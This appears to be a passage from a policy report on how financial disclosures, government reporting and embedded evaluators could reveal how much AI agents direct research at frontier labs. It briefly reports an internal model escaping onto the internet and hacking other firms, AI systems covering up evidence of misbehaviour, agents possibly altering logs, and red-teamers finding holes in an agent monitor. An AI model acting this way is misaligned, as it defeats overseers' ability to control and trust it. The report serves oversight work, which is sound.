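SpaceX's agents could still be doing a great deal of research that nobody outside the company has measured. When a lab hasn't reported on its automated research, outsiders can't safely count a surge in its spending as either a true or a false alarm. With only one independently assessed lab, they can't estimate the false alarm rate. Anthropic's record does suggest that the rate is high for compute growth, because the company's compute bill was already growing nearly fivefold per year before its research sped up.

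## Changes to financial reporting that would show the shift

Anthropic's accounts gave no clear sign that its research was speeding up, largely because they combined spending on agents with every other cost of building models. Regulators could require companies to report spending on agents separately.

Three recent sets of recommendations deal with AI in company reports. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that Congress created to advise the agency on investors' interests, adopted one in December 2025. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, published another, *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026). The third comes from Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. None of them would make a company divide its compute by use, so the changes that would help most have other sponsors or none:

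| Change | Who could require it | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost shown inside each expense line | FASB or the SEC | Chan and colleagues, for research expense only, as a figure for companies to track |
| Compute divided among customers, training, experiments and agents | The SEC or Congress | Anthropic, IFP and Chan and colleagues in different forms, but not as a securities rule |
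| Separate figures for AI labs inside larger groups | FASB | **No formal proposal** in the three sets |
| Commitments listed by year and purpose | The SEC or FASB | **No formal proposal** in the three sets, though the SEC required a table by year until 2021 |
| Prompt notice when compute allocation crosses a threshold | The SEC | **No formal proposal** in the three sets, though Strauss and colleagues want prompt notice of AI incidents |

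### Compute by expense line and by use

The expense table that companies will start publishing for 2027 has a row for pay but none for compute. FASB could add one that covers rent, depreciation and electricity for AI chips, so that the figure is comparable between labs that rent their chips and labs that own them. The invented lab's accounts would then show that compute is exactly 75% of research expense, instead of at most 75%. Chan and colleagues consider this ratio only moderately sensitive, because it reveals no techniques or capabilities. But a longer training run would still change the ratio in the same way as automation would.

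A table of compute by use would be far more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest seven categories: evaluation, experiments, internal inference, serving customers and three stages of training. They expect that labs already track most of this to manage costs, and suggest that software could label each job when staff or agents submit it. Comparing internal inference with inference for customers would help distinguish automation from ordinary growth, which raises both.

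Even these categories would not show when an agent designed an experiment, because firms would still record its cost under experiments. The table therefore also needs IFP's distinction between experiments designed by AI and by people. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal aims to inform the government rather than shareholders.

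### Two quarters at the invented lab

Suppose the invented lab publishes such a table. It counts an experiment as agent-directed if an agent chose the design, even if a person approved it. All amounts are in millions of dollars, except the chip-hours:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Present accounts** | | |
| Revenue | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Cost of revenue | 750 | 750 |
| Research and development | 2,000 | 2,000 |
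| **Model disclosure** | | |
| Researchers' pay | 500 | 450 |
| Final training runs | 375 | 375 |
| Generating training data | 250 | 250 |
| Experiments that people direct | 625 | 350 |
| Experiments that agents direct | 125 | 350 |
| Research agents' own inference | 125 | 225 |
| *All research compute* | *1,500* | *1,550* |
| Research chip-hours (millions) | 750 | 750 |
| Compute for paying customers | 750 | 750 |
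| Compute for free users | 250 | 250 |

Under present rules, a reader would see no change. The new expense table would show that $50 million of research expense had moved from pay to other costs. That could mean automation, but the table would look the same if the lab had cut some staff and made a training run longer.

The model disclosure rules out the longer training run. It shows that agents directed $250 million of research compute in the first quarter and $575 million in the second, so their share rose from 17% to 37%. The lab used no more chip-hours for research than before and took no compute from customers, so the agents' experiments replaced people's. Research compute cost $50 million more only because prices rose. Spending on the agents' own inference also rose from 12.5% to 22.5% of spending on serving users, which business growth can't explain.

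A reader still couldn't tell whether the agents' experiments were any good. If those experiments were much worse than the ones they replaced, the lab's research might have slowed. The table measures how much of the research the agents direct, so an outsider would need separate evidence of how fast the models are improving.

### Labs inside larger groups

In accounting, a segment is a part of the business that can earn revenue and whose results top management regularly reviews. A central research lab can easily fall outside that definition. FASB could extend it to any research unit that accounts for, say, a tenth of a group's research expense. The unit would need to publish only its costs, which would avoid arguments over how much of Google's revenue Google DeepMind had earned.

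This disclosure would make shifts much easier to see. A $1 billion shift between projects equals about 0.25% of Alphabet's revenue, but 6% of the $16.8 billion that Alphabet-level activities cost in 2025. Combined with a table of compute by use, the disclosure would also replace the weakest step in Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute, a judgement about how Google divides its non-cloud chips. Alphabet could publish the figures without waiting for a new rule.

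### Commitments by year and purpose

The SEC could bring back its old table of obligations by year and add columns for firm, conditional and cancellable amounts. The case for this has become stronger since the SEC dropped the table, because *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that companies are increasingly paying for data centres through leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles, and that these structures "obscure contingent obligations".

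Purpose is harder to report, because a lab can use the same chips for customers or research. The column would have to give the lab's current plan, with an "undecided" option. Changes to the plan might be more useful than the plan itself. If the invented lab first assigned $1.8 billion of its $3 billion in 2028 capacity to research and later raised that to $2.5 billion, outsiders could learn of the shift before the chips were running. But a plan is much harder to audit than a payment, and a lab that wanted to reveal nothing could mark all its capacity "undecided".

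### Notice when allocation crosses a threshold

The best model for a threshold notice is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. A company must report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, although the US attorney general can delay the report to protect national security or public safety. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has made these reports more timely and easier to compare, and want a similar item for AI.

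But their proposed item would not cover the invented lab. It applies when AI meaningfully affects operations, customers, compliance or results, for example when a model misprices loans. They deliberately exclude changes in the technology itself, so a lab whose agents had doubled their share of research at no extra cost would not have to report the change.

A threshold notice would instead be due when, for example, agents directed more than half of research compute. The SEC would have to choose a period over which to average that share. If the share jumped from 20% to 60% overnight, a four-week average would pass 50% after three weeks, and a 13-week average after nearly ten. Even the 13-week average would reveal the change sooner than the quarterly report, which can take 136 days at a new filer like Anthropic. A big training run that people planned would distort a shorter average more, so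 the calculation should probably leave out final training runs.

Without a fixed trigger for disclosure, companies mostly use event-driven filings for good news. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 such filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify their tone. About two thirds were positive. Most concerned commercial deals or results, and few mentioned safety.

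### Where the regulators stand

The SEC seems unlikely to require any of this soon. Its *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record that the Investor Advisory Committee adopted its recommendation 14 to two, with two abstentions. The committee was concerned about a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee wants companies to define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of it internally and in consumer products.

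The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee would fit AI disclosures into existing parts of Regulation S-K, including Item 303 on known trends, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). The committee's recommendation on internal use of AI would cover research agents if their use was material, but a lab could probably comply with a description in words. The recommendation also doesn't bind the SEC, as Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) notes.

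SEC chairman Paul Atkins told the meeting that investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) also expresses doubt that the SEC will act, but says companies could use the recommendations as a guide to good practice.

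Since then, the SEC has mostly moved toward less disclosure. Besides its plan for half-yearly reports, it has proposed cutting what companies disclose about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). In September 2026 it also proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting (Atkins, 2026, *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*). Repeal would remove one way for Anthropic's investors to ask for a compute table.

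The SEC's head of enforcement says staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. Enforcing existing rules could deter a lab from making false statements about its agents, but it doesn't require the lab to publish the share of compute they use.

FASB's recent work is about accounting in general, not AI. Its new rules cover expense disaggregation, government grants and share-based pay (Duman, 2026, *FASB and SEC 2026 Roundup*). Its chair is planning further projects and expects companies to get the option of half-yearly reports (Cohn, 2026, *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*). Even so, the new expense table is probably the most useful thing FASB has done for anyone trying to follow automated research.

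Even a willing regulator might be too slow. FASB published its draft of the expense table in July 2023, and companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year will publish their first tables in early 2028. If a compute row proposed in January 2027 took as long, it would first appear in mid-2031. The SEC received the first reports under its cybersecurity rule 21 months after proposing it, so a threshold notice proposed in January 2027 would start in October 2028 on the same timetable. If lab leaders are right about when full automation will arrive, voluntary disclosure may be the only kind to arrive in time. Anthropic could include a compute table in its first annual report, due in March 2027.

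### Whether better guidance is enough

In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, the Partnership on AI argues that companies can improve their reporting without new rules, but need better guidance on applying existing standards. Its draft, dated July 2026, recommends what companies should disclose about governance, strategy, risk management and metrics. The possible metrics include operating costs, capital expenditure and savings from developing AI. The draft doesn't recommend reporting how compute is divided between customers and research, or between people and agents.

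Companies could start using this approach immediately, and the same guidance would work for a bank as well as an AI lab. The Partnership on AI also warns that unnecessary detail can hide important information, which is a fair concern about a prospectus with 93 pages of risk factors.

But under the guidance, companies should ignore any requirement that would produce immaterial information. The invented lab could comply and still publish nothing about its agents, because its revenue and expenses haven't changed. The draft also rates SEC filings as of limited use to safety researchers.

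The Partnership on AI's stronger argument relies on European sustainability standards, which also count effects on people and society as material. None of those standards is about AI, but a company must report a material effect even if no standard covers it. A large lab subject to those rules might therefore have to discuss automated research because of its risks to the public. The lab would still choose its own measurements, so outsiders might get a better explanation but no figures they could compare between labs.

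### What rivals could learn

Labs have good reasons to keep their compute allocation secret. Chan and colleagues rate its sensitivity as high because it reveals a lab's resources and how productively the lab uses them. They also note that in 2024 many labs stopped disclosing the compute behind their largest training runs. METR reports that Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers."

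A strong objection to publishing every row of the sample disclosure is that rivals could infer from a jump in final training runs that a new model is a few months away. But the lab could combine that row with the one for people's experiments and still report the agents' share. It could also round that share to the nearest ten percentage points, which would still show the invented lab's rise from about 20% to about 40%. Rivals would learn that agents were doing more research, but not how to build those agents.

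Another option is to publish only an average for the industry. Chan and colleagues suggest this for confidential reports to governments. It would protect individual labs but give poor warning. If one of five equally large labs raised its agents' share from 10% to 60% and the others stayed at 10%, the average would rise only to 20%.

One risk of publishing the agents' share to shareholders, instead of giving it only to regulators, is that investors might encourage labs to raise it. Investors who believe that automated research is the way to win may reward the lab with the highest share and push its rivals to catch up. Strauss and colleagues expect disclosure to discipline companies instead, because markets reward good risk management with cheaper capital.

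### Relabelling and auditing

Chan and colleagues worry that labs might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A lab raising money might prefer to exaggerate it.

The easiest way for a lab to understate automation would be to have an engineer approve each experiment and then call it human-directed. If the invented lab did this with all its agents' experiments in the second quarter, the reported share would be 15% instead of 37%, and automation would seem to have fallen slightly. The definition should therefore depend on who chose the experiment's design. The agents' own inference is also a useful check, since the lab would have to explain why it had nearly doubled. A lab that changes its categories should also recalculate earlier quarters using the new ones.

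Auditors have no standard method for checking chip-hours, but they could adapt existing ones. They already compare expenses with suppliers' invoices, and they could also compare total chip-hours with electricity use. At an average of $2 per chip-hour, the lab's $2.5 billion of compute in the first quarter equals 1.25 billion chip-hours, or about 580,000 H100s running constantly for 90 days. At 1,450 watts each, they would need about 840 megawatts. If electricity records showed about that much power, a report of twice as many chip-hours would be hard to defend.

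Electricity bills don't show who directed an experiment, so auditors would also have to check individual jobs. They could select 400 at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its cost, as they often do with invoices. If agents directed 37% of the compute, the sample estimate would usually be within five percentage points of that. With a 5% false alarm rate, comparing two such samples would detect a rise in the agents' share from 50% to 60% about 89% of the time. An outside analyst with estimates as uncertain as Epoch AI's for DeepMind would detect a ten-point shift in compute between customers and research only 16% of the time.

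These calculations assume that reviewers can tell who designed each experiment. Researchers and agents often develop ideas together, so deciding who designed what may be the largest source of error. Where the figures appear also matters, because auditors check the notes to the annual accounts but not management's discussion or an 8-K. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor metrics like these, and those evaluators may be better than accountants at judging experiments.

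### Using securities law to protect the public

Securities law exists mainly to protect investors, which limits how easily the SEC can require disclosure for other purposes. Congress can still require such disclosure by statute, as it did in several provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

One provision made listed mining companies include their safety violations in their financial reports, and file an 8-K within four business days when inspectors find an imminent danger. The safety records were already public on a government website, but *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that including them still reduced violations by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines that the rule didn't cover. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Managers apparently paid more attention to a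 number once investors received it in a financial report. However, the figures came from government inspectors, and an AI lab would calculate its own.

The act's conflict minerals rule was much less successful. It requires companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where mining can finance armed groups. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that only 30% of the companies that reported in 2014 could say whether their minerals came from the region, and that 49% could the next year.

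*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) found that the law increased battles by 44% and looting by 51% in areas with an average number of gold mines. In 2024 the GAO concluded that the rule had not reduced violence in the eastern Congo.

A lab could trace its own chips far more easily than a phone maker can trace its tin. The greater concern is that companies may respond to a disclosure rule in ways that defeat its purpose. Some buyers responded to the conflict minerals rule by avoiding Congolese minerals altogether, which also hurt legitimate miners. A lab that feared bad publicity might keep people nominally in charge of experiments they no longer understood.

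### Private companies

New reporting rules for public companies would not apply to a lab that stays private. Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on the JOBS Act of 2012. Before the act, a company had to report publicly once it had 500 shareholders. The threshold is now 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't qualify as wealthy or expert investors. Employees who receive shares as pay don't count, and a special-purpose vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people invest through it.

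Strauss and colleagues propose counting the investors behind each investment vehicle and narrowing the exemption for employees. They also suggest requiring companies to register once they have raised a set amount privately, such as $1 billion, or have 250 shareholders. A $1 billion threshold alone would probably cover every frontier lab in the US, since Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the first half of 2026.

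The proposal dates from October 2025, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic has since listed and OpenAI has filed to do so, which weakens the objection for now. It would still apply to newer American labs and to foreign ones that don't raise money from US investors. Reporting rules that apply to any company training a large enough model, whoever owns the company, would cover more of these labs.

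## Reporting to governments and independent evaluators

Securities law applies only to companies with enough shareholders and covers only what matters to investors. Governments can avoid both limits by requiring AI labs to report directly on automated research, publicly or confidentially, regardless of who owns them. Labs can also let independent evaluators examine their internal records and publish what they find.

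### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. That much computation would take about a month on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Covered companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of those internal risks.

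Every company the law covers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

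None of these laws requires a lab to disclose how it divides its compute. The California and New York frameworks cover internal models, but IFP notes that neither has requirements specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a 2026 incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

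The revenue threshold leaves another gap. An independent lab that sold nothing and used all its chips for research would fall below it, so California would require the lab to report incidents but not to publish a framework or send summaries of its internal risks. Yet the lab would have more compute for research agents than one of the same size that also served customers.

The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

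### The federal reporting duty of 2023

For a short time, the US government could ask companies about compute more directly. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the company's security and the results of its safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

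After a pilot survey, the department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Every quarter, companies would have had to say whether they had trained such a model or acquired such a cluster, or planned to within six months. They would have had 15 days after the quarter ended to report, then 30 days to answer the department's questions. Even if the department had sent its questions at once, news of a change on the first day of a quarter could have taken 136 days to reach it, exactly as long as such news can take to reach investors through Anthropic's quarterly reports.

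METR sent the department suggestions on testing and security in October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, and the department never finalised it.

The rule would probably have been poor at detecting automated research anyway. Agents could run a thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each, using as much compute in total as a reportable training run, without any single experiment reaching the threshold. Officials would have learned from the cluster reports how much computing power a company had, but not how the company used it. The owner of rented chips might have filed the report instead of the company using them, in which case SpaceX, not Anthropic, would have reported Colossus 1. The department's follow-up questions could have been more useful if officials had asked who was directing the experiments.

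### Proposals to collect compute allocation

Current proposals differ mainly over who should receive the data and whether labs should have a choice.

Chan and colleagues want governments to build systems for confidential reporting. They suggest starting with how a lab distributes its compute, the share of its research spending that goes to compute, its use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert controls. These metrics are more informative together. A lab that gives agents more compute but keeps them away from important decisions is much less worrying than one that also lets them decide what to train next.

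Toner and colleagues suggest that companies report detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public. They think the government could again use the Defense Production Act to make companies report privately. One of their indicators compares the compute used for AI-designed experiments with the compute used for human-designed ones, because this could show how much a company's leaders trust its agents' research judgement.

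Toner and colleagues also give a good argument against a mandate. Some workshop participants with government experience said that labs were already willing to share information with agencies informally. A legal duty to report could give lawyers more say over what labs share. It could also require metrics that soon go out of date, as a rule written in 2023 about large training runs would have done. A regulator could keep the metrics current by reviewing them every year, but it is harder to stop lawyers from becoming cautious.

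IFP wants labs to publish their compute breakdowns voluntarily. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how models should behave. This is slightly odd, because IFP also argues that the public interest in a company's research automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, which seems like a reason to make disclosure mandatory. IFP would also place staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, inside the labs, where they could presumably see allocation data without any reporting rule.

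Two bills in Congress would require reports about internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, much as California does. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But according to IFP, the bill applies to a model that does this "when unprompted," so it may not cover agents researchers have told to run experiments.

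*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November 2026, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under this plan, the evaluators inside labs are the most likely to collect allocation data. They would need some of it to enforce the wait, because they would have to check which models the research agents are running.

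Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large labs can afford evaluators more easily than small labs can. A high compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but not a new lab trying to catch up with Anthropic.

### A compute report every two weeks

The most detailed plan comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would work as follows:

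1. The lab logs every job on its chips, including who owns it, which chips it uses, its code and data, and any agent that started it.
2. AI systems and people classify each job by whether it could improve the capabilities of the lab's models.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds back into training. Customers use another 19%, and 7% is idle. Other research and safeguards against misuse take 4% each.

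These published categories wouldn't separate agents' work from people's work. But the logs would record which agent started each research job, so a lab could estimate the agents' share with almost no extra work. The estimate would be too high if agents often started experiments that people had designed.

Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the lab had classed as *not* improving capabilities, chosen at random but with more weight on projects that used more compute. If a tenth of the compute in that class was really for capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though readers would still have to recognise it from the lab's own description.

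Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if the lab tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a lab could hide a six-point shift toward research, but it could hide a ten-point shift only if it had overstated its research beforehand. That is much more accurate than outside estimates. Labs could still try to get around the rules, for example by running research on chips the report doesn't cover.

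Under one proposal, labs would first put the report in the framework they publish under SB 53, and later move it to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. The threat of liability is expected to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully.

### Evaluators inside the labs

METR's experience with Anthropic is the best evidence of how much independent evaluators can see. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about their own use of AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

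Anthropic had even more control over a later review of part of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic did neither. But the METR team worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it couldn't check the report's claims against the underlying data.

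The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

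Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and it gives compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and have them publish their reasoning about the risks. This could work well for the share of research compute used by agents, if somebody asks the evaluators to check it.

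For its November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. Its list of what they saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes metrics on the main stages of training, the training compute used in each, and forecasts for a future model. No public filing contains anything close to this. Even so, Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

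OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication, so a finding about a sudden shift in its research could reach the public late.

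One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Weak monitoring is also a problem for compute reports, which would depend on logs of what agents do. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If agents can alter the logs, a report based on them could be wrong even if everyone at the lab is honest.

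### What Anthropic redacted

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions make METR's conclusions much harder to check but probably didn't change them. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so Anthropic couldn't secretly remove the evidence behind a finding.

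METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations." This is a bigger problem because another analyst might have read the same evidence differently. Tadepalli, for example, argues that extra research compute explains much of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Readers need figures for that compute to judge who is right. Anthropic could have published an index of its research compute, with October 2025 set at 100. Rivals would have learned how fast that compute was growing but not how many chips Anthropic used.

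Changing the scope of an assessment can do more damage than redacting it, because redactions leave a visible gap, while a scope change can stop evaluators from looking at all. Even an evaluator with good access is in a weak position if its client can narrow the questions. Anthropic dropped the planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. The check wouldn't have measured the agents' share, but it would have tested whether an outsider could verify the same kind of allocation figure.

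Even a heavily redacted report can reveal something that public documents don't. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted by Chan and Huamani). Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wishes it had redacted less. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then read the full evidence and, if they kept it confidential, Anthropic's competitors would not see it.

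### How evaluators compare with auditors

A financial auditor tests whether invoices, contracts and payroll records support the accounts, but has little reason to ask whether an agent or a person designed an experiment. The auditor could therefore confirm a total that doesn't show whether research was automated. METR's staff can ask researchers who or what designed an experiment, but METR's assessment wasn't designed to check whether Anthropic's compute records matched its suppliers' bills. An evaluator could therefore draw sensible conclusions from incomplete data.

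Auditors also have much more power than independent evaluators. A listed company needs an audit to file valid annual accounts, and it can't redact the auditor's opinion. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab employees.

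One member of the METR team behind the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. An accounting firm would normally take someone off an audit as soon as such talks began. However, unlike auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help with its staff shortage.

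METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic partly answers Gyges. METR had publicly found fault with Anthropic's February risk report before Gyges wrote in September, and in November it disputed part of the August report. But METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and Gyges is right that METR has no way to insist on that access.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have less power, since bank supervisors can demand records and order changes by law. But METR publishes its findings, while bank supervisors generally keep theirs confidential.

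### Comparing the three channels

The table compares public accounts under current rules, a confidential report to the government like the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, and evaluators working on the terms METR has at Anthropic. It assumes the government would ask for a breakdown of compute, which the 2024 proposal did not require.

| | Public accounts | Confidential reports to government | Embedded evaluators |
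|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 181 days | Up to 136 days to reach officials | Possibly days for the evaluators, but weeks or months for the public |
| Detail | Total research expense, with no figure for agents | Whatever the government asks for | Internal data, job records and interviews |
| Verification | Annual audit | Weak, unless officials can inspect records | Depends on what the lab lets evaluators check |
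| Coverage | Listed companies | Every lab above a threshold, including private ones | Labs that agree to take part |
| Public accountability | Anyone can read them, and investors can sue | The public relies on officials to act | The public gets conclusions but often not the evidence |

In the hypothetical lab, agents' share of research compute rose from 17% to 37% in a quarter without any change in the lab's accounts. Officials who had asked for a compute table would learn of the shift, but perhaps not until the following quarter. An evaluator with access to the lab's job records could notice it within days, but might then need months to assess it and agree on what to publish.

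Independent evaluators seem the best option for speed and detail, but only while the lab cooperates. A lab with something to hide is the most likely to limit their scope or end their access. Confidential reporting to the government works better for such labs, because the government can punish them for refusing to report. Its main weakness is that officials might miss a warning or decide not to act on it, and nobody outside would know. Publishing each lab's figures, even in rounded form, would let outsiders ask why the government hadn't responded.

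The three approaches would work better together. A lab could publish a rounded figure for the agents' share every quarter. Auditors could check the total chip-hours, and evaluators could check who designed a sample of the jobs. Each group would do work it already understands, and neither would have to publish details that labs want to keep from rivals.

A voluntary version could start with the labs that already give evaluators access. The pilot in early 2026 included Google and Meta, whose group accounts show very little about their AI labs. It did not include xAI, so outsiders still have little information about that lab besides SpaceX's accounts.
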